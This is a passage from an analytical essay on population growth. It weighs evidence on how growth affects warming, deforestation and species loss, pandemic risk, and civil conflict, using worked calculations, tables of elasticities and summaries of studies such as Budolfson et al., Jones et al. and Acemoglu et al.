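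The slow-growth path is now out of reach, since the world passed 8 billion people in 2022 and is still growing. The 16–29% is a share of the emissions cuts needed, which are smaller than total emissions, so the figure can make the modeled effect look larger than it is.

In *Is Less Really More*, Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025) used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, to estimate how much warmer the world would become if its population did not shrink. In one simulation, the population followed the UN's medium projection from 2022 to 2100 and then fell, with women having 1.66 children on average. In the other, fertility in every country below replacement level jumped at once to 2.04 births per woman, and the world's population eventually settled at about 13.5 billion.

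By 2200 the second world had 90% more people than the shrinking one, a difference of just over six billion. Under current climate policies it was 4.25°C warmer than before industrialisation, compared with 4.17°C in the shrinking world. With much slower progress on clean energy, the figures were 6.36°C and 5.89°C. In an ambitious scenario where warming only just exceeded 2°C by 2100, the temperature difference disappeared. A version with 11 regions, which accounted for most of the extra births happening in high-emitting countries such as China and the United States, gave 4.29°C for the larger population. The researchers did not assume that having more people would lead to more inventions in clean energy, and the difference in warming stayed small in all 192 combinations of assumptions they tested.

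The Musk Foundation helped fund the study, and Elon Musk often warns of population collapse, but anyone can check the core argument by hand.

### The timing argument

Let population grow at a rate g and let emissions per person fall at a rate d. Yearly emissions then shrink at the rate d − g, and adding up all future years gives

total emissions = past emissions + E₀ / (d − g)

where E₀ is this year's emissions. Past emissions equal about 50 years' worth at today's rate. If the population shrinks by 0.2% a year and emissions per person fall by 1.8%, future emissions are E₀ ÷ 0.02, or another 50 years' worth, which makes 100 in all. If the population stays constant instead, future emissions are E₀ ÷ 0.018, or about 56 years' worth. After two centuries the constant population would be about 49% larger than the shrinking one, but it would have added only about 6% to the CO₂ that people have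 ever released.

The effect is small because changes in birth rates take a long time to change the size of a population. If a population grows 0.2 percentage points a year faster, it takes about 50 years to become 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. Even when fertility rose everywhere to replacement at once in the DICE simulations, the two populations did not differ by more than 10% until 2080. Emissions have to fall much sooner. By 2025 the world had nearly used up the CO₂ it could emit while keeping warming to 1.5°C, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Climate, a Capital Problem*, a chapter of its 2026 report on inequality. Most children born this year will start work in the 2040s, when net emissions need to be near zero for governments to meet their targets.

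Some models find larger effects because they let population change faster than it can. Budolfson and colleagues point out that the economists Gerlagh, Lupi and Galeotti compared populations of 8 to 12 billion in 2060, although the UN's 95% prediction interval for that year was only 9.7 to 10.7 billion.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumed fall in emissions per person. The United States cut its emissions per person by more than 2% a year between 2000 and 2020, but the global average has dropped only slightly since the early 2010s. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the conflict in Iran has disrupted oil supplies. If yearly emissions shrank by only 1% a year with a declining population, then by the same formula a constant population would emit about 17% more total CO₂ than the declining one, rather than 6% more. In earlier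 work by Budolfson and Spears that assumed no climate policy, large falls in fertility lowered eventual warming from 7.1°C to 6.4°C. Population growth therefore matters most for the climate if governments fail to control emissions.

For the same reason, it makes little difference to the climate whether the UN or IHME is right about the peak. Their projections for 2100 differ by 1.4 billion people, about as much as the populations in the DICE simulations differ at that date. The resulting difference in warming this century is probably less than a tenth of a degree.

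### Who emits and where the growth is

Population is growing fastest where people emit least. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest tenth of Americans have a carbon footprint more than forty times that of the richest tenth of Nigerians, and over 500 times that of the poorest tenth. Worldwide, the top 1% account for 15% of emissions from the goods and services people consume, and the bottom half for 10%. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, 2025) puts the top tenth's share at 47%.

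If the 2 billion people the UN projects will be added before world population peaks all belonged to the poorer half of humanity, and emitted as much per person as that half does today, population would rise by 24% but emissions by only about 5%.

The Earth4All team goes further, arguing in a Project Syndicate commentary that consumption by the richest 10%, not population size, is the main reason humanity is overstepping the planet's limits. The underlying report blames the richest quarter. Its main evidence is a simulation in which everyone has the same standard of living, including $15,000 of income and 6,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Even in the gloomier scenario, up to 12.5 billion people could live at that level. However, Callegari and Stoknes acknowledge that their model has no strong feedback by which damage to nature stops economic growth. The simulation therefore can't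 show that sharing resources among 12.5 billion people would be safe, only that there is enough to share.

The usual reply is that poor countries intend to become rich. China's emissions per person rose from about 3 tonnes in 2000 to more than 8 tonnes in the early 2020s, while its population grew by only about a tenth. Outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Liddle found an income elasticity of emissions of about 1, meaning that doubling income per person roughly doubles emissions per person unless technology changes. People in the poorer half of humanity emit about a fifth of the world average. If their incomes grew by 3.5% a year and emissions kept pace, they would reach today's average in about 47 years, and each additional person would then emit as much as the average person does today.

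The reply is sound, but it means the kind of energy these countries build matters more than the number of people who will use it. Most fossil-fuel facilities run for twenty to forty years, so a government that builds solar plants instead of coal plants in the 2030s reduces emissions well before a lower birth rate could.

Population growth can also make a given amount of warming more harmful by exposing more people to its effects. About 89% of the people exposed to floods live in low- and middle-income countries, where nearly all the growth will happen. Poorer families have less money to rebuild after a flood or move somewhere safer. *Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure* (Henderson, Jang and colleagues, 2024) finds that projected population growth would reduce incomes more than even the most extreme of the widely used climate scenarios, and that population growth and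 climate change would do the most damage in similar places.

### Farmland, forests and species

Births in Kinshasa and Stockholm affect the same climate, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, but they put pressure on different forests. The climate models provide little information about these local effects. Budolfson and colleagues left out biodiversity and simply assumed that emissions from clearing land rise in proportion to population. Kuruc (2026), a co-author of that study, argues more broadly that a smaller population would bring negligible direct environmental benefits. The evidence on habitat is more mixed.

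Farming is the main cause of habitat loss on land. Fields and pastures cover a little under half of the world's habitable land, and livestock and their feed take up about four fifths of that area but supply less than a fifth of people's calories. Cutting meat and dairy production by a fifth would therefore free about 16% of farmland, about as much as a 16% smaller population with the same diet would.

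Higher yields have allowed the world to feed a growing population with little more cereal land than it used in 1961. In the tropics, whether population growth drives deforestation depends on who is clearing the forest. Ruth DeFries of Columbia University and colleagues compared forest loss in 41 tropical countries between 2000 and 2005. Loss was higher where cities were growing and farm exports were large, but rural population growth made no detectable difference. In Brazil, where most cleared land becomes cattle pasture, yearly deforestation in the Amazon fell by more than 80% between 2004 and 2012 as the government tightened enforcement, although the population kept growing.

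In the Congo Basin, by contrast, families clearing small plots by hand caused about 84% of forest disturbance between 2000 and 2014, according to a satellite study by Alexandra Tyukavina of the University of Maryland and colleagues. The yearly rate of such clearing in primary forest doubled over the period, while the region's population grew by roughly half. These farmers mostly grow food for themselves and nearby towns, so population growth leads to more clearing unless yields rise.

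Future losses are likely to follow this second pattern. David Williams, Michael Clark and colleagues projected in 2021 that almost 90% of about 20,000 land animal species would lose habitat to farming by 2050, with especially heavy losses in sub-Saharan Africa. Raising yields, changing diets and wasting less food would prevent most of these losses. Population is only one influence on yearly losses. In 2024 the tropics lost a record 6.7 million hectares of primary forest, 80% more than in 2023, largely because of fires in hot, dry conditions.

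The effect on species depends on how much habitat is left. Ecologists often use the rule

S = cA^z

where S is the number of species that an area A can support, c is a constant, and z is commonly about 0.25. Losing a tenth of a forest eventually costs it about 3% of its species, and losing half costs 16%. The remaining half then holds 84% of the original species, so each further hectare matters more than the hectares before it. Growth of the same size therefore does more damage in Madagascar, which has already lost much of its forest, than in Gabon, which still has most of its own.

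A smaller population would not restore all of this. In Earth4All's more hopeful scenario, the population falls to about 6 billion by 2100, and diets and farming change a great deal. Nutrient and air pollution return to safe levels, but Callegari and Stoknes find that land use and biodiversity are still outside safe levels at the end of the century.

### The range of elasticities

| Harm | Elasticity | Basis |
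|---|---|---|
| One year's CO₂ emissions | about 1 | Liddle; cross-country data |
| The same, if growth is among the poorer half at today's emissions | about 0.2 | shares of consumption emissions |
| Warming by 2200, after a change in birth rates now | 0.03–0.12 | Budolfson and colleagues |
| Cereal land worldwide since 1961 | about 0.14 | FAO data |
| Smallholder forest clearing in the Congo Basin | 1–1.7 | satellite data, 2000–2014 |

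The figures for warming come from DICE simulations in which a 90% difference in population went with 1.9% more warming under current policies and 8% more in the pessimistic case. They measure only the effect of a change in birth rates from now on. Most of the growth to 10.3 billion will happen anyway because of population momentum, and it has a larger effect on the climate because it comes sooner. Each 1% of extra population adds at most about 0.5% to warming, since emissions respond in proportion to population but about half of the CO₂ in the calculation has already been emitted. At that limit, growth to the UN's peak would add 12% to warming and growth to IHME's peak 9%, compared with a population that stayed at 8.2 billion. The true figures are lower because the extra people won't all arrive at once.

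The highest figure for the Congo Basin is based on attributing all of the increase in clearing to population growth, including any part that resulted from the end of the war there in 2003. Even at an elasticity of 1, a country whose population doubled would clear twice as much forest each year if its farmers kept their present methods. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which holds more than half of the basin's rainforest, is on course to double its population within thirty years.

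## Pandemics

Most new human diseases begin in wildlife or livestock. Farmers who clear forest in the Congo Basin, for example, come closer to wild animals, some of which carry viruses that can infect people. To cause a pandemic, a pathogen has to cross from an animal into a person, pass between people well enough to keep going, spread around the world with travellers, and outpace what doctors and governments do to stop it. Population growth affects each of these four steps differently.

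### Crossing from animals to people

A spillover is the transmission of a pathogen from an animal to a person. Each contact between a person and an infected animal carries a small chance of spillover, so twice as many people living in the same way should have about twice as many spillovers.

Viruses can also reach people through livestock. In Malaysia in 1998, bats contaminated fruit near pig farms with Nipah virus, pigs ate the fruit, and people caught the virus from the pigs. According to *Emerging and re-emerging vector-borne and other zoonotic RNA viruses*, 265 people developed encephalitis and 105 of them died, and the outbreak led to a cull of more than a million pigs. Livestock numbers depend on diets as well as population. By the FAO's count, the world has almost seven times as many chickens as in 1961, but only 2.6 times as many people.

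*Global trends in emerging infectious diseases* (Jones, Patel and colleagues, 2008) compiled 335 instances of a disease emerging between 1940 and 2004. About 60% of the diseases came from animals, and 72% of those came from wildlife. The paper divided the world's land into 18,307 one-degree squares and compared those where a disease had emerged with the rest. Population density predicted emergence for every type of disease studied. Population growth of more than 25% in ten years did not predict the emergence of diseases from wildlife, but was associated with more drug-resistant infections.

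Doctors are more likely to notice a new disease where there are laboratories, and laboratories are mostly in rich countries and large cities. Jones and colleagues allowed for this by counting how often each country appeared in the addresses of authors in a leading journal of infectious diseases. Their correction gives every part of a country the same score, so it treats a remote county in Montana as if it were watched as closely as New York. *Infectious disease emergence and global change*, a 2012 critique, also criticizes the database because 64 of its 335 entries are cases of drug resistance, often several in the same microbe.

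Allen, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Global hotspots and correlates of emerging zoonotic diseases*, made a finer correction for research effort, which they measured in each grid square by searching the text of more than 1.2 million medical articles for place names. They studied 147 diseases that had emerged from wildlife since 1970. The share of urban land was by far the best predictor of emergence before the correction, but its effect largely disappeared afterward, and more densely populated squares had slightly lower risk. The squares at highest risk had tropical forest, many mammal species and changing farmland.

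*Assessing the risk of diseases with epidemic and pandemic potential* (Fanelli, Cescatti and colleagues, 2025) studied nine diseases that the World Health Organization considers epidemic threats, including Ebola, Nipah and Zika. It compared 115 places that had outbreaks between 1975 and 2020 with places that had none on record, using travel time to the nearest clinic to allow for missed outbreaks. Population density had a larger effect on risk than any other factor. Risk also rose with the number of livestock, but only up to a point.

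The two corrections probably err in opposite directions. Medical articles mention populous places more often, so a correction based on them removes part of any real effect of population. Travel time to a clinic is a cruder measure and may leave some of the reporting bias in place. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate population, cities and research effort. For their final map they assumed, rather than estimated, an elasticity of 1, meaning that the number of new diseases is proportional to the number of people, other things being equal.

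These studies also compare different places at roughly the same time, so they give indirect evidence of what happens as one place's population grows. Population is also rarely the only cause of an outbreak. In *Characteristics of the 100 largest modern zoonotic disease outbreaks*, the largest outbreaks had 3.2 contributing causes on average, compared with 1.9 for ordinary ones.

### Whether spillovers are increasing

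Population growth should have produced a visible rise in spillovers over the past sixty years. Meadows, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) found such a rise in *Historical trends demonstrate a pattern of increasingly frequent and severe spillover events*. The researchers worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that sold outbreak-monitoring services. They counted 75 outbreaks of Ebola, Marburg, Nipah, Machupo and the first SARS virus between 1963 and 2019. They left out influenza, insect-borne diseases, constantly circulating diseases and viruses with few recorded deaths, because better surveillance could most easily create a false rise in those. Outbreaks increased by about 5% a year. Deaths increased by 8.7% a year, or 5.1% without the West African Ebola epidemic.

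At 5% a year, outbreaks would have become about 15 times as frequent over the 56 years, while the world's population grew 2.4-fold. If spillovers are proportional to population, other factors increased them about another sixfold. Population growth could explain the whole rise only if the elasticity were about 3, but even a risk proportional to the number of pairs of people would have an elasticity of only about 2.

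Some of the reported rise in spillover between species may not be real. *Distinguishing True Spillover Trends from Surveillance Bias in Detected Cases* (Gilbertson, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) tested three common statistical methods on simulated data with a known spillover rate. All three could show an increase when the true rate was stable. When applied to 27 years of records of rabies in South African cattle, independent methods all estimated a decline in cases, but their estimates of its speed differed more than threefold.

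Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* that international agencies have overstated the trend. Plague now causes only small outbreaks although there are far more people to infect, and yellow fever was a much greater burden a century ago. They also note that HIV entered humans when the world had fewer people, decades before doctors identified it in the 1980s. These examples show that medicine and public health can outweigh population growth, but they are weak evidence of how many new viruses cross into humans each year. Jones and colleagues still found an increase after their correction, with a peak in the 1980s that they attribute largely to infections in people with HIV.

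### Becoming a human disease

Most spillovers die out. A pathogen can keep spreading only if R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1. In a simple model, a single case starts a lasting chain of infection with probability 1 − 1/R when R is above 1, and zero otherwise. If crowding raises R from 0.9 to 1.1, that probability rises from zero to about 9%, but if it raises R from 2 to 2.2, the probability rises only from 50% to about 55%. Density therefore matters most for pathogens with R close to 1.

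Population growth may have helped HIV become a pandemic. Nuno Faria of Oxford University and colleagues used genetic data to trace the pandemic strain to Kinshasa in about 1920. They argued that the city's growth, its railways and changes in the sex trade helped the virus spread.

Simony and Kennedy, two biologists at Pennsylvania State University, asked whether the pathogens that spill over most often are the most dangerous. Their model, which Simony and Kennedy (2026), in *Pathogen host jump risk is not predicted by spillover rate*, set out, treats each spillover as a coin toss with an unknown chance of success. A pathogen that has infected people thousands of times without taking hold has probably shown that it can't. When spillovers are frequent, the chance that a pathogen establishes itself comes close to

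1 − 1 / (1 + cF/P)^a

where P is the number of years in which it has already been able to reach people, F is the number of future years under consideration, c is the future spillover rate divided by the past one, and a describes how common hopeless pathogens are thought to be. The spillover rate itself drops out. With a = 0.1, the value Simony and Kennedy use as an illustration, a pathogen with a 100-year record of failure has a 4.0% chance of establishing itself in the next 50 years. One that first reached people five years ago has a 21% chance.

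Extra spillovers still add risk. Population growth makes future spillovers more frequent than past ones, which raises c. If c is 1.26, the 100-year-old pathogen's chance rises from 4.0% to 4.8%, an elasticity of about 0.8. Growth can also bring people into contact with animals that are new to them, and under the same formula those contacts are the most dangerous. Simony and Kennedy warn that the model is not ready for use on real pathogens.

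Between September and November 2025, 19 people in four countries caught highly pathogenic strains of bird flu and two of them died, according to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*. The H5N1 virus has infected people since 1997 without establishing itself in humans. That record is reassuring if the lineage now circulating in wild birds and cattle is, for practical purposes, the same pathogen. Yuksel and Mideo (2026) point out in *Host jumps need not be common just because spillover is* that nobody knows how much of the record still applies to a new lineage.

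### Critical community size

After an epidemic, most people are immune, and the pathogen can survive only if it keeps infecting people who are not. The critical community size is the smallest population in which a disease persists without dying out by chance. For measles, *Urban Scaling of Health Outcomes*, a review of research on cities and disease, gives about 300,000 to 400,000 people, citing the work of the statistician Maurice Bartlett.

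Measles persists only above a threshold population because it needs enough births to supply new cases. Before vaccination, nearly every child caught measles once, so the number of cases in a year roughly matched the number of births. A city of 400,000 with 20 births per thousand people has 8,000 births a year. Each measles case infects the next about two weeks later, so the city has about 300 cases in an average fortnight, while a town of 20,000 with the same birth rate has about 15. Measles comes in waves, and after a big epidemic the town's cases can easily fall to zero. The town then stays free of measles until a visitor brings it back.

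The population a disease needs to persist varies with the disease and with the birth rate. *Estimating the Duration of Pertussis Immunity Using Epidemiological Signatures* puts this threshold for whooping cough in England and Wales at 150,000 to 250,000 people before vaccination and 800,000 to a million afterwards. Conlan and Grenfell (2007), in *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*, calculate that measles needs a smaller community in poor countries with high birth rates, because more children are born who can be infected. According to *Think globally, act locally*, a study of measles in many countries, the absolute number of unvaccinated newborns matters more than their share of the population. A country with a million births and 90% coverage has as many unprotected babies each year as one with 200,000 births and 50% coverage. Worldwide, the number of births has been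 falling since about 2012, so diseases that depend on babies for new hosts already have fewer potential hosts each year, even though the total population is still growing.

Population size mattered a great deal for infectious disease when communities were small and isolated. Measles could hardly have persisted in humans before there were cities of several hundred thousand people. Ariane Düx and colleagues have dated its split from a cattle virus to about the sixth century BC, when such cities were appearing.

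A pathogen can persist in communities that are each too small to sustain it if they are connected. *Modelling transmission of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus in camel populations* puts the critical community size for the MERS virus at 10,000 to 70,000 camels, far more than any herd contains. The virus still circulates in Africa and the Middle East because herders and traders move camels between herds. People now travel between communities on a larger scale. Once travellers connect all large cities, a pathogen that dies out in one can return from another, and the relevant population is the whole world. That population is already about 20,000 times the measles threshold and would be about 26,000 times the threshold at the UN's projected peak, an increase that hardly affects whether a disease that can already persist will continue to do so.

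### Worldwide spread

Air travel has grown much faster than population. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, a 15-fold increase, while the world's population doubled. Suppose that cases of a new disease double every four days and that a fixed share of infected people fly abroad. Fifteen times as many passengers would bring the first case to another country about four doublings, or roughly two weeks, earlier, which could matter a great deal to a health ministry. A population 26% larger, travelling at today's rates, would bring it little more than a day earlier, which would rarely matter.

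Pandemics do not seem to be much deadlier in larger cities. *Urban Scaling of Health Outcomes* lists six studies of the 1918 influenza. Death rates were generally higher in cities than in the countryside, but among cities the researchers found either a weak link between death rate and size or slightly higher rates in smaller cities. One likely reason is that most people have close contact with a similar number of others at home, school and work, whatever the size of their city.

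If nobody takes precautions, the share of people infected in the end, z, follows from

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

which gives 80% when R is 2. The equation has no term for population. If such a disease killed 1% of those infected, it would kill about 66 million people today and 82 million at the UN's peak, but each person's risk of dying would be the same.

### Deaths, medicine and the market for vaccines

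The US death rate from infectious disease fell from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 36 in 1980, according to Gregory Armstrong and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The population tripled over those years, yet annual deaths fell from about 600,000 to about 80,000. Cleaner water, better food and housing, vaccines and antibiotics contributed. Worldwide, the WHO estimates that annual deaths from infectious disease, childbirth and malnutrition together fell from about 16 million in 2000 to about 10 million in 2019. The world's population grew by 26% in that time, the same percentage the UN projects between now and the peak.

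Such progress is not guaranteed. The WHO estimates that Covid-19 led to almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, directly or by disrupting other medical care.

A larger population may have contributed to the decline, if more people produce more scientists and more ideas. It also provides more customers to share the cost of developing a vaccine, but the saving per person is small. A development cost of $1 billion comes to 12 cents per person among 8.2 billion people and 10 cents among 10.3 billion.

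Companies' incentive to develop a vaccine depends more on purchasing power than on the number of people who need it. Companies had Covid vaccines ready for use within a year of the virus's discovery, after decades of public research and with governments in rich countries promising to buy hundreds of millions of doses. Malaria infects more than 200 million people a year, but the first malaria vaccine, whose development began in the 1980s, was not recommended by the WHO for wide use until 2021. Population is growing mainly in poorer countries, so this growth will give companies more reason to develop vaccines only if incomes there rise or donors pay.

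### How often extreme epidemics happen

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated the yearly chance of a very deadly epidemic from records going back to 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population at the time. In the 395 epidemics they used from before 1946, when medicine did little to stop them, the chance of an epidemic fell slowly as intensity rose, so that one ten times as intense was about a fifth as likely. They combined this pattern with the number of epidemics that began in each period.

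The 1918 influenza killed about 5.7 people per thousand each year, which would be 47 million a year today. The estimated chance of an epidemic at least that intense was about 1.1% a year at the time and is about 0.25% now, or once in 400 years. It fell even though the population more than quadrupled, because fewer epidemics now begin each year. If diseases emerged three times as often, the chance would roughly triple, to once in 127 years.

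Milder pandemics are much more likely. An epidemic with Covid's recorded death rate would occur about once every 59 years, a yearly chance of 1.7%. *Pathogens and planetary change* (Carlson, Brookson and colleagues, 2025) counts ten pandemics since 1900, a rate of 8% a year, but most of these killed far fewer people than the 1918 influenza.

Suppose, then, that the yearly chance of a serious pandemic is 2%. The chance of at least one in 50 years is

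1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 64%

If the risk is proportional to population, a 26% larger population raises the yearly chance to about 2.5% and the 50-year chance to about 72%. These figures would be higher if risk rose faster than population, and lower if it rose more slowly.

| Elasticity | Yearly chance after 26% growth | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6% | 55% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 68% |
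| 1 | 2.5% | 72% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 80% |

The calculation assumes that pandemic risk is proportional to population, so each additional person adds as much risk as the average person does now. In practice, someone who clears forest or keeps pigs beside a bat roost adds more than the average, while someone born in a city flat may never touch a wild animal and so add less. The calculation also assumes that surveillance, hygiene and vaccines do not improve, and that livestock and travel per person stay the same. It leaves out pandemics that start in a laboratory, which depend more on the number of laboratories and how carefully they are run than on population.

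The 72% also overstates the effect of growth over the next 50 years, because it is calculated with the peak population from the first year. On the UN's path, the population would average about 15% above its 2024 level over those years, which gives about 69%. IHME's lower path gives about 68%. Even at the UN's peak, cutting the risk per person by about a fifth, through safer farms and markets or faster detection, would cancel the whole increase in risk.

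## War and civil conflict

Unlike the spread of a pathogen, war requires people to decide to fight, so population growth can make war more likely only by giving people more reason to fight or by weakening the governments that would otherwise stop them.

Most of the research is about civil conflict, in which a government fights an armed group within its borders. The most widely used dataset, from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), counts a conflict once the fighting kills 25 people in a year. Other datasets count only civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths.

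### Competition for land

In the 1990s the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued that population growth leads to violence where it makes farmland, forests or water scarce. In his account, a powerful group often sees that a resource is becoming valuable and takes it, and the people who lose out move to worse land or to cities, where they compete with those already there. He thought hungry neighbours rarely attacked each other directly. One of his examples is the Senegal river valley, where new dams in the 1980s were expected to make the land far more productive. Mauritania's ruling elite rewrote the rules on land ownership, and in 1989 the government expelled tens of thousands of black Mauritanians.

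Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson (2020), in *Population and Conflict*, turn a similar idea into a model. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and wages fall while rents rise. Suppose that

output = land^(1/3) × workers^(2/3)

If the number of workers doubles, the wage falls by 21% and the rent on a hectare rises by 59%, so a hectare's rent is worth twice as many days' wages as before. Fighters give up wages for a chance to win land, so fighting becomes more tempting for a small band that can keep a field of a given size. If the winning side has also doubled in number and shares the land equally, each fighter gains no more than before, measured in days' wages. The mechanism should therefore be strongest where a few powerful families can take land for themselves, as in Homer-Dixon's account.

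Homer-Dixon's critics, among them the Norwegian researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch, objected that he had picked places where violence had already broken out, and that many crowded places are at peace. Rwanda is the most cited case, but Bangladesh is much more densely populated. Hutu militias killed more than half a million Tutsi in Rwanda in 1994, when farmland was very short, and the economists Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau heard Rwandans argue that war was necessary to bring the population into line with the land. But Homer-Dixon himself, in a 1996 study with Valerie Percival, concluded that scarcity had played at most a limited part in the genocide. They put more weight on the insecurity of the ruling elite, which was fighting Tutsi-led rebels.

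Statistical tests have given the scarcity theory little support. In 1998 Wenche Hauge and Tanja Ellingsen found that deforestation, land degradation and water scarcity all raised the risk of smaller conflicts, but Ole Magnus Theisen could not reproduce their results ten years later. In his own analysis only very severe land degradation made conflict more likely, and poverty and weak institutions mattered more. In *People vs. Malthus* (2005), Urdal also found no strong link between population growth and conflict, except where fast growth coincided with a shortage of land.

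### Young men with few prospects

Henrik Urdal, a political scientist at PRIO, is better known for his work on age structure. Young men do most of the fighting in civil wars, and many researchers suspect that a country is less stable when it has a youth bulge, an unusually large share of young people. Rebels may be able to recruit more cheaply, because young people who face more competition from their peers for jobs have less to lose by joining. Young people may also have more to be angry about if schools, employers and political parties have no room for them.

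Urdal (2006), *A Clash of Generations?*, tested whether countries with larger youth populations had a higher risk of conflict between 1950 and 2000. According to Urdal's 2012 summary for the United Nations, each additional percentage point of 15- to 24-year-olds in the adult population was associated with a more than 4% higher risk of conflict, after controlling for income, democracy and earlier conflicts. Where young people made up more than 35% of adults, the risk was 150% higher than in countries with an age structure typical of rich countries. The association was particularly strong in harsh autocracies, but highly democratic countries showed a similar effect.

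Two well-known studies of civil war, by James Fearon and David Laitin and by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, had found no effect of youth. They divided the number of young people by the whole population, including children, while Urdal divided it by the number of adults. If half of a country's people are under 15 and a fifth are between 15 and 24, young people are 20% of the population and 40% of adults. If birth rates fall until only a quarter are under 15, while the 15–24 group is still a fifth, young people remain 20% of the population but drop to 27% of adults. Urdal's choice is reasonable, since young people compete for jobs with older adults and not with children, but a finding that depends so much on the denominator is less secure than it looks.

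Later work has narrowed the claim. Yair and Miodownik (2016), in *Youth bulge and civil war*, found that the youth share helped explain non-ethnic wars but not ethnic ones. An analysis on New Security Beat, a blog on population and security, similarly found only a weak link between a country's age structure and wars over territory, which usually set a government against ethnic separatists. The economists Bricker and Foley found that a youth bulge was not enough by itself. The number of young people relative to the labour force predicted violence better in their analysis.

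Young countries also tend to be poor, with little schooling, so an apparent effect of age on conflict may be due to poverty. *Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict* separates the two in sub-Saharan Africa by using droughts. A drought reduces the number of babies who are born and survive, which leaves fewer 15- to 19-year-olds later, whatever the state of the economy by then. When this age group was 1% larger, the chance that a country was in conflict rose by 2.3 percentage points. The effect appeared only for low-intensity conflict, and the size of the age groups just below and above made no difference. The result for people in their early twenties is odd, since they are at least as likely to fight. Children who live through a drought may also grow up poorer and in worse health, so these groups may differ in more than size.

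### State finances and rival elites

The American sociologist Jack Goldstone argued in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) that population growth can break a state by straining its finances and dividing its elite. England's population roughly doubled between 1500 and 1640, and prices rose about sixfold because farms could not keep up. The Crown's income came largely from rents and taxes fixed by custom, so it did not keep pace with the cost of soldiers and officials. The number of gentry families grew faster than the number of offices, and their sons competed for places at court, in the Church and in the law. By 1640 the king was short of money, the elite had split, and London was full of young workers whose wages bought less than their grandfathers' had. Civil war began two years later. After 1660 the population stopped growing for several decades and prices settled.

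China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1850, but the government hardly increased the number of official posts. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, had failed the civil service examinations four times.

This theory is harder to test than the others because it requires three things to go wrong together. It also fits modern states less well, since income and sales taxes rise with prices. A modern version would involve graduates who cannot find suitable work, and Urdal cites Goldstone's observation that rapid growth in the number of educated young people preceded several historical upheavals. However, Acemoglu and colleagues found no consistent link between education and conflict. They did find that population growth raised the risk of state failure, although civil war is a common reason for states to fail.

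### New medicines as a test

Large countries have more civil conflict than small ones, but this does not show that growth causes conflict. War kills people and drives them abroad, which hides any effect population might have on conflict, and population growth often coincides with rising incomes or changes in government. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, something that changes population for reasons unrelated to politics.

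Acemoglu and colleagues used the spread of penicillin, other antibiotics, vaccines and the insecticide DDT from the 1940s to predict population growth. Countries where more people had been dying of malaria, pneumonia, tuberculosis and ten other diseases benefited most. For each country, the researchers added up the 1940 death rates from these thirteen diseases, setting each rate to zero once an effective treatment existed worldwide. On average, this predicted a population about 45% larger by 1980, roughly half of the actual growth. The main sample has about 50 countries, very few of them in Africa, because most African countries lack reliable cause-of-death records from that time.

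A 10% larger population led to 0.62 more years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s. Population nearly doubled on average over that period, which accounted for about 4.2 more years of war in the 1980s.

| Sample or type of conflict | Extra years of conflict per decade for 10% more people |
|---|---|
| All civil wars, 1940s to 1980s | 0.62 |
| Conflicts over natural resources | 0.92 |
| Conflicts not over natural resources | 0.09 |
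| More densely populated countries | 0.93 |
| Less densely populated countries | 0.33 |
| All civil wars, 1940s to 2000s | 0.30 |

Scarcity theory predicts this pattern. Population growth also increased conflict in countries whose economies grew slowly, but not in those whose economies grew fast. Controlling for the share of young adults made little difference to the result.

The researchers found a similar effect inside Mexico, which had no civil war in either decade. In the 1940s and 1950s the government sprayed against malaria, and the population grew faster in the roughly 1,200 municipalities whose climate best suited the disease. In the 1960s newspapers reported 3.0 violent protests per 100,000 people in those municipalities and 1.6 elsewhere, while peaceful protests were equally common. Most of the difference came from protests over land and other resources, and population growth had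 a larger effect where there had been drought.

The medicines may have affected conflict in other ways, such as by improving health, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask readers to treat the estimates with caution. A more damaging objection comes from a chapter that Überfuhr wrote with David Kreitmeir in the doctoral thesis *Economic and Demographic Development* (2022). They rebuilt the instrument from the historical death records. When they used only national death rates, leaving out figures from towns, the estimate hardly changed, but its confidence interval widened to include zero.

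They then divided the countries by whether they had completed the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, by 1940. The 25 that had not were mostly in Asia and Latin America, and the 26 that had were mostly in Europe. The first group's population grew much faster after 1940, but it had already been growing faster since 1900, before the new medicines. Within the first group, populations did not grow faster in countries with a larger predicted fall in disease, and within the second they tended to grow more slowly in such countries. The instrument therefore mostly separates the two groups. Many countries in the first group also became independent after 1940, or were places where the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves found larger effects where the two powers had intervened more.

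The evidence from the medicines does not settle whether population growth causes conflict. Überfuhr concludes that it has no causal effect once the transition is taken into account, but the estimates within each group are too imprecise to support such a firm conclusion, since they allow for a large effect in either direction.

The replication also shows that the original estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. The same equation implies that a country with no population growth would have had about 3.5 fewer years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s, but the average country had spent only about nine months of the 1940s at war.

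### Drought as a test

That study does not cover Africa, where most future growth will happen. *Population Size and Civil Conflict Risk* (Brückner, 2010) used drought as an instrument for population size in 37 sub-Saharan countries between 1981 and 2004. It found that a 5% larger population raised the risk of civil conflict by about six percentage points.

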